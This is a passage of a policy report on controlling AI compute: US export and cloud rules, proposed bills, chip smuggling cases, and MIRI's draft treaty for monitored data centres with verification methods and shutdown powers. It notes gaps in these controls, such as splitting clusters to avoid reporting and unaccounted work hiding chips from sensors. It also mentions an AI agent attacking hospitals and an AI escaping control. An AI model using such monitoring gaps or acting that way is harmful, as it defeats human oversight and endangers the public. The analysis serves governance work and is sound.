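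Suppliers must ask data centres how they check their customers and who owns those customers. If a site will not say, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives suppliers a strong reason to insist on an answer. The requirement also gets customers abroad checked without sending inspectors, but it relies on documents that a dishonest site could forge.

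The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for recipients with American headquarters or an American parent, if the Commerce Department receives regular reports. An Amazon site in Malaysia would probably qualify, but a local competitor would need a licence.

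### Does BIS have this power?

BIS's old guidance treats cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Companies could use that guidance to challenge this rule, as well as the June order to Anthropic. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that BIS can now regulate the service without a new law. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it that power, but Congress has not passed the act. A company challenging the rule could cite BIS's support for the act as evidence that BIS does not already have the power.

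BIS could answer that it is regulating the use of American chips, as export law has long allowed, and that the service is only evidence of that use. This argument is reasonable when a supplier is about to ship new chips, but weaker when a foreign company bought its chips legally and has only taken on a new customer.

According to National Law Review, BIS claims that the ban is not new because a 2023 rule on exports "for an entity" in China already covered rented compute. If so, many data centres in Southeast Asia broke the law for three years while BIS's own guidance suggested that they had not, which makes BIS's position harder to defend. A court might uphold the new rule but refuse to punish the data centres for past conduct.

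### Customer checks for American cloud providers

The remote-access rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it appears to leave out chips that go straight into an American data centre. A different proposal, which Commerce issued in January 2024, would cover foreigners who rent those chips. It would require American cloud providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. Providers would also have to find out who really owned a corporate customer, and tell the department when a foreigner trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

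The proposal is based partly on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, so it remained pending after Biden's 2023 order on AI was revoked. It was still a proposal in July 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns* (2026), and there is no sign that Commerce has finalised it since.

These checks would provide records and some verification. Heim and colleagues emphasise that records help investigators trace an incident to a real person or company, which nobody could do quickly in July. The proposal would also let Commerce restrict or forbid accounts for foreigners who use American clouds for malicious cyber activity, a more precise enforcement power than closing a data centre.

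A rule that covers only foreign customers would not help with the mid-sized American firm whose agent attacks hospitals. Heim and colleagues want providers to record and check domestic customers too, but only those using enough compute to build the most advanced models. The firm's two rented servers would fall far below any such threshold.

### Reporting the largest clusters

An authority that wants to stop a model needs to know which sites could be running it. Biden's 2023 order would have given the government a list of the largest sites by requiring companies to report the location and computing power of any cluster that could in theory do 10²⁰ calculations a second. SB 1047 later used the same threshold. Neither specified the precision of the calculations, so the number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends on the precision assumed.

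| Precision | Calculations a second by one H100 | H100s needed for 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | About 1 × 10¹⁵ | 100,000 |
| 8-bit | About 2 × 10¹⁵ | 50,000 |
| 8-bit, with a shortcut that skips zeros | About 4 × 10¹⁵ | 25,000 |

A site would need roughly 200 MW under the first figure and about 50 MW under the last, so two honest companies with identical sites could have reached different conclusions about whether to report. The threshold would also have caught smaller sites as chips improved. Nvidia's later B200 does about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit calculations a second, so only about 22,000 chips would be needed to reach it. The order counted the machines in a single data centre, so a company could have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between two sites.

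BIS proposed a rule in 2024 to carry out the order through regular reports. Developers would also have had to report safety test results and the measures protecting their equipment, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Takes On AI*. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule. No federal rule now requires a company to tell the government that it has built a cluster of this size.

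### Senator Warner's two bills

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a package of AI bills that would restore some reporting. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes two of the bills.

The Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (S.5054) would cover every data centre with a power demand of at least 25 MW, enough for roughly 12,000 to 14,000 H100s. New sites would have to send estimates of their electricity and water use to the energy department and the environmental regulator 180 days before opening. Existing sites would have to report within 180 days of the law's passage and then every year. Penalties could reach up to $50,000 a day for negligent failures to report and up to $100,000 a day for knowing ones. The bill would override confidentiality clauses in contracts, which now keep much of this information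 secret.

The main purpose is environmental. Another part of the bill would deny a tax break to AI data centres without a green-building certificate. But the reports would also include the site's backup capacity and the fuel it stores, so officials would know how long it could keep running after a utility disconnected it. The government would publish the reports, so a saboteur could make the same calculation. A better version would publish the water and electricity figures and keep the backup power details confidential.

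The reports would not show which chips a site has or whose models run on them. The bill also does not name a federal enforcer, although states could choose to enforce it.

The Secure AI Act (S.5061) would require developers to give the National Security Agency the weights and software of a powerful model at least 21 days before releasing it, and to enter the model in a public register. The bill defines a powerful model by what it can do, which avoids Newsom's objection to thresholds based on size. An executive order from June 2026 already invites developers to provide such access up to 30 days before release, but they can refuse.

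After a week's notice, a developer that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. The agency could advise the developer to fix a problem but could not block the release. Even so, early access might have helped with Fable 5, since officials would have had three weeks to look for the weakness that Amazon's researchers reported two days after the release. Early access would also create another copy of the weights that foreign spies could try to steal.

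King & Spalding think neither bill is likely to pass in its current form before the session ends in January. A smaller House bill from May, H.R. 8711, would have CISA identify the data centres that count as critical infrastructure and plan their defence.

### Could any of these tools stop a running site?

| Tool | Status in December 2026 | Capacities | Power over a running site |
|---|---|---|---|
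| Validated end-user programme | Repealed | All four | Could end future shipments |
| AI Diffusion rule | Repealed, never enforced | All four | Could end future shipments |
| Remote-access rule | In force | Records, verification, enforcement | Can make a foreign site drop a customer |
| Cloud customer checks | Proposed | Records, verification, some enforcement | Could close a foreigner's account |
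| Cluster reports | Revoked | Records | None |
| S.5054 | Proposed | Records | None |
| S.5061 | Proposed | Records, verification | None |

The validated end-user programme shows that licence conditions are of limited use in an emergency. BIS could suspend a site's status, which would stop further chip deliveries under the programme, but the chips already there would keep working. A data centre halfway through an expansion might comply immediately, while one that already had all the chips it needed could delay.

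Export law is stricter about chips that arrived illegally, which nobody may knowingly use or service. BIS used similar reasoning in May 2025, when it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world "risks violating" American rules (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). In principle, BIS could tell a foreign operator that running its smuggled chips was a new offence. An operator with business in the United States might then switch them off, but one without any would probably ignore the warning.

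The June order to Anthropic is the only export control that has stopped a leading AI model, and it worked because the company was American and obeyed. The order controlled access to a model but gave no one authority over a data centre.

A Florida law that took effect on 1 July 2026 forbids public electric utilities from knowingly supplying large facilities that a "foreign entity of concern" owns or controls, ArentFox Schiff reports. If this applies to existing customers, a utility might have to disconnect a running data centre. But the disconnection would depend on who owns or controls the site, not on what its computers are doing, and the site's backup generators would start as usual.

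### Smuggling and enforcement

The argument for tighter checks depends on how many chips escape the present ones, and nobody has a reliable count. The sudden rise in imports to Southeast Asia may reflect evasion, but rented compute explains at least part of it, and renting appeared to be legal at the time. Criminal cases are better evidence. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. The $2.5 billion case from March 2026 is far larger, but the charges have not been proven.

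Prosecutors do not need to prove that a seller was certain where the chips were going. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) reports that awareness of a "high probability" can be enough, and that a customer's signed promise may not protect a seller who ignored warning signs. Courts have rarely tested this standard in export cases.

In June, the maximum civil penalty was just under $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Bills in Congress would raise it to $1.2 million or four times the value, and give prosecutors ten years instead of five to bring a case. For a $160 million scheme, the maximum would rise from $320 million to $640 million. Either sum would ruin most sellers, so the longer deadline for bringing a case may matter more than the higher fine.

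### Trade and privacy objections

The chip industry opposed the Diffusion rule from the first day. Jason Oxman of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, said the rule threatened to "fragment global supply chains", according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided" in a statement quoted in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), and complained that it covered technology already found in gaming computers. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said when she announced the rule that it would help keep the best technology from adversaries while letting partners share its benefits.

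Nvidia's complaint about ordinary hardware was overstated, because the Diffusion rule let each buyer import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The objection to requiring licences for nearly the whole world was stronger. The November rule burdens most buyers less, because it concentrates on countries where BIS suspects diversion and on customers with Chinese owners. But its adoption also counts against the view that foreign data centres needed no regulation, since an administration that had promised fewer restrictions decided, after eighteen months without the Diffusion rule, that it had to regulate them.

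The privacy objection is that customer lists and usage records reveal business secrets, and that governments may misuse them. Heim and colleagues reply that providers should normally keep the records themselves and hand them over only when they find a violation or receive a lawful demand. They would limit the scheme to the few companies that use enough compute to build the most advanced models, and they warn that some measures under discussion in 2024 might be too broad.

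That reply works for their own scheme but not for Commerce's cloud proposal, which would make providers collect personal details from foreign customers however little compute they rent. Yet the broader proposal is the one that might help trace an AI agent running on two servers. A compromise would be to make providers keep basic identity records for everyone who rents AI chips, at home or abroad, but require officials to get a court order before seeing small customers' records, unless an attack is under way.

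The law in a foreign data centre's own country may forbid it to give a customer's details to an American supplier. The November rule treats a data centre that cannot answer for this reason much like one that refuses. Some may buy their chips elsewhere instead. BIS's warning about Huawei was meant to discourage that, but a data centre that no longer needs anything from an American company has little reason to heed it.

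## A proposed international agreement on monitored data centres

American export rules have little effect on a foreign data centre whose operator no longer wants American chips. Governments could cover such data centres by treaty, and could agree on how to stop dangerous AI work before an emergency began. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, has drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition against building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe. Scher and colleagues fear that building it sooner could lead to human extinction, and think the halt might have to last decades.

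The draft has no legal force, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the political will to adopt it. Most of it is about preparing for a possible shutdown: finding the chips, gathering them where inspectors can monitor them, and agreeing who can order them switched off.

### Limits on training

The draft limits the number of calculations in a training run because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.

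- Below 10²² calculations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, after checking that the code uses only permitted methods.
- Above 10²⁴, training is banned, though the coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

Further training of a finished model has a separate limit of 10²³. People could keep using models whose weights are already public, but could not greatly improve them.

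The ban starts at a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. It would have prohibited training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because better algorithms will get more out of the same amount of computing. They also count an 8-bit calculation the same as a 16-bit one, which avoids SB 1047's ambiguity about precision.

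The table converts the limits into hardware. Like Scher and colleagues, it assumes that H100 chips reach half their theoretical 8-bit speed.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²³ | Time to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (two servers) | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 50,000 (the 100-megawatt site) | 3 minutes | 34 minutes | 6 hours |

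*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes a dispute over whether such limits should count only a model's initial training or also later training and inference. MIRI's draft leaves out inference, so a developer could make a permitted model more capable by letting it work longer on each question.

### Gathering the chips

Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, in one place or joined by a fast network, would have to be in a site declared to the coalition. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Countries would have 120 days to find and gather these clusters. They would then update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

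Private owners could keep their large data centres where they are if they accepted monitoring. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

Two eight-chip servers hold exactly 16 H100s, so the rule does not cover them. They are also enough to run a trillion-weight model, so the mid-sized firm whose agent attacks hospitals could keep its servers in an undeclared building. Scher and colleagues left out such servers deliberately, because they judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence, and wanted people to be able to go on using them. But a treaty based on that judgement would do little about an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

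Smaller clusters of chips are harder to find. Clusters of 100,000 chips are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000. To find smaller ones, officials would need sales records, inspections and interviews with people such as cooling technicians. They might also visit every aluminium smelter, because a smelter draws as much power as a large data centre and could conceal one.

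Scher and colleagues expect sites with more than 10,000 chips to be registered on the first day and those with more than 1,000 by the tenth, but their timetable leaves clusters of about 16 chips until the second year, long after the 120-day deadline. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s would fill two 100-megawatt sites and, working together, could exceed the training limit in under three hours.

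New chips are easier to track than existing ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

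### Who could switch the chips off

If inspectors could not tell whether a site was doing only permitted work, the coalition's technical body could require the operator to power off the chips, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. The technical body could also pause an approved training run if the model showed worrying abilities. In an emergency, officials would already have people inside large sites and a register of those sites, neither of which anyone had during the attack in July.

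Scher and colleagues think that closing data centres would probably cause little collateral damage, but the Daejeon fire suggests otherwise for buildings that also house essential services. The draft agreement would help reduce this risk by asking countries to avoid keeping AI chips beside unrelated computers. This is meant to make inspection easier, but a hospital's records would also be safer in a separate building.

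The agreement's weak point is that the United States and China could each veto any decision of the technical body. Inspecting a suspected secret site would also need both to agree. Either country could therefore stop an inspection or a shutdown on its own territory and keep the chips running, although refusing would look suspicious.

Under the draft agreement, countries would respond to violations with measures such as sanctions at first, and could escalate to cyberattacks or military strikes against the hardware as a last resort. Scher and colleagues argue that stating this threat openly would deter cheating. It might, but a government that misread the evidence could start a war over a data centre doing permitted work.

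Their commentary mentions mutual kill switches as a less violent option. These would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters if one of them left the treaty. This would avoid the veto, but either country could use its switch in an unrelated crisis or lose control of it to hackers. The commentary also suggests chip licences that several countries must renew, which look safer because a country whose rivals refused renewal would have some time to negotiate before its chips stopped working.

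*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training above a set limit. It would control access to the necessary hardware, or allow large clusters to exceed the limit only with authorisation.

### Why waiting could remove the option

Governments that see no need for such a treaty now may want one later. In *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) argues that the treaty may no longer work by then and describes three main technical dangers.

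The first is that chips spread to more owners and countries. Most AI compute may still be in large, visible sites, but the untracked remainder matters if it is enough to train a dangerous model.

Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. At the slower rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. At the faster rate, the same reduction would take about 13 months. Both MIRI papers therefore propose restricting research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

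Once a dangerous model exists, its developer cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. Training leaves copies on many machines, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Governments would then have to watch every small cluster that could run the model.

Barnett lists fifteen such developments and rates how easily governments could undo each one.

| Can governments reverse it? | Developments |
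|---|---|
| Yes | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; governments fail to deter violations |
| With difficulty | Existing chips become untraceable; chip production spreads; developers learn to train models across scattered clusters; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; world politics makes agreement harder |
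| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; a new method needs far less computing; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; an AI system that can spread and survive without human help escapes control |

The ratings are judgements, but the pattern is plausible because a government can reverse its position on inspections, while knowledge of an algorithm cannot be withdrawn once it is published.

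Barnett also argues that governments should act early because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. This is reasonable for precautions that impose little burden, but it is a weaker argument for burdensome ones because it would apply equally well at any date.

He recommends measures that he expects to cost relatively little today:

- Find existing stocks of AI chips, act against smuggling, and require new chips to prove their location in order to work.
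- Sell fewer chips directly to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead.
- Restrict exports of chip-making equipment, so that production stays in a few countries.
- Pay for research into monitoring chips.
- Require developers to report their models' abilities, incidents and hardware, and protect employees who reveal violations.
- Exchange information with rival countries about large data centres and progress in AI.

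The location requirement is much stricter than the Chip Security Act's, which a company might meet by counting its stock. Steering small buyers to the cloud would make chips easier to track, but it would also strengthen the five American companies that already own most of the world's AI compute.

### Checking a rival's data centre

Confirming that a site is off is fairly simple. Inspectors can disconnect the chips, seal the breakers, and leave cameras and a power meter behind. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. The meter would have to be sensitive, because two servers draw only about 20 kilowatts.

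Checking that a running site does only permitted work is much harder. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others. One relies on security features inside the chip, and the other five are outside it.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Devices record the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Some versions could fit existing chips, but technical and security problems remain |
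| Sensors | Meters measure power use and other physical signs of activity | Could fit existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready to use, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and well precedented, but people can lie |
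| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use for other treaties, but outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

The sensors would be part of a method called compute accounting:

1. The operator declares every job that its chips have run.
2. Inspectors rerun samples of those jobs on a small cluster that both countries trust, to check that the declarations are true.
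3. Sensors show roughly how much work the chips did in total.
4. Inspectors check that the declared jobs account for all of it.

Small monitoring errors matter at a large site. If the sensors account for 99 per cent of the work at the 100-megawatt site, the missing 1 per cent could hide 500 chips, which could exceed the treaty's training limit in about 23 days.

Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activity involving thousands of chips over several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would do about 10²⁵ calculations, ten times the limit in the MIRI draft. So even if every layer worked as intended, a country might carry out a run that the treaty bans undetected.

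A cruder method avoids much of this accounting. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site's chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. The outside links can carry a model's answers but are too slow for the corrections that chips exchange during training.

On the earlier traffic figures for a trillion-weight model, 128 chips could run eight copies, whose answers would take up about half a megabit a second. At two bytes per weight, one full set of corrections to the weights would be two terabytes, which would take about six months to send at one megabit a second, and training needs many such exchanges. However, 128 chips could reach 10²⁴ calculations by themselves in about three months. A group of 16 would need two years, and could still run the model.

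This method needs inspectors and small changes to the cabling, but no access to the operator's code. New techniques for training with fewer exchanges could weaken it, which is one reason the MIRI draft would restrict research on them.

Barnett and colleagues give continuous monitoring of data centres their top rating for readiness, while Scher and Thiergart think the vast majority of verification methods need years of research. The two views are compatible if governments accept crude controls first. Governments could soon post inspectors and cut cables, but they cannot yet reliably tell what a rival's chips are computing.

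### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the United States' technological lead, but argue that racing towards superintelligence would be even riskier. The draft would limit the losses by letting existing models keep running and allowing research on specific applications, such as drug discovery. That depends on inspectors being able to verify the work. If they had to power the chips off instead, the 100-megawatt site would lose about $2.4 million a day in rent, at the rental price assumed earlier.

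Military sites are a harder problem because armed forces and intelligence agencies may refuse to admit foreign inspectors to their data centres. The draft therefore allows more automated checks and less physical access there, so sites whose operators have the strongest reason to hide something could get the lightest inspection. Barnett replies that satellite images, power lines and purchase records would reveal some of what inspectors could not see. He also points to the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But data centres are harder to verify than missiles, which inspectors can count, because a data centre can switch from permitted to forbidden work without any visible change.

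The treaty would also concentrate power. Governments would track researchers and restrict what they could publish, and two countries could amend the rules for everyone else. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse, because the first company to control a superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. Readers who doubt that superintelligence is near will find this unconvincing, since the surveillance would begin immediately. Baker and colleagues propose some protections, such as limiting verification to large-scale computing and keeping models and data confidential.

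The agreement cannot start unless both the United States and China accept it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Yet Chinese officials have already objected to possible tracking features in American chips, and would presumably object more strongly to a foreign kill switch.

Scher and colleagues therefore outline a gradual approach. The two governments would first promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems, building on a 2024 understanding that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons. They would then set up secure communication channels, share the locations of their data centres and give notice of large training runs. They would test inspections before accepting binding limits. The early steps require few resources and would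 be useful even if the talks went no further, because a direct line between the governments could help stop an attack launched from either one's territory.

Finally, many people doubt the premise. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, while the rest put the chance lower. Scher and colleagues reply that governments guard against far smaller risks in fields such as nuclear power. This is a good argument for precautions, but it does not show that a decades-long halt is the right one.

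Barnett's case for preparation depends less on the premise, because a government that only wanted to slow or steer AI development would need much of the same equipment and information. He concedes that full monitoring of training would be less useful to governments that prefer lawsuits or companies' own safety reports.
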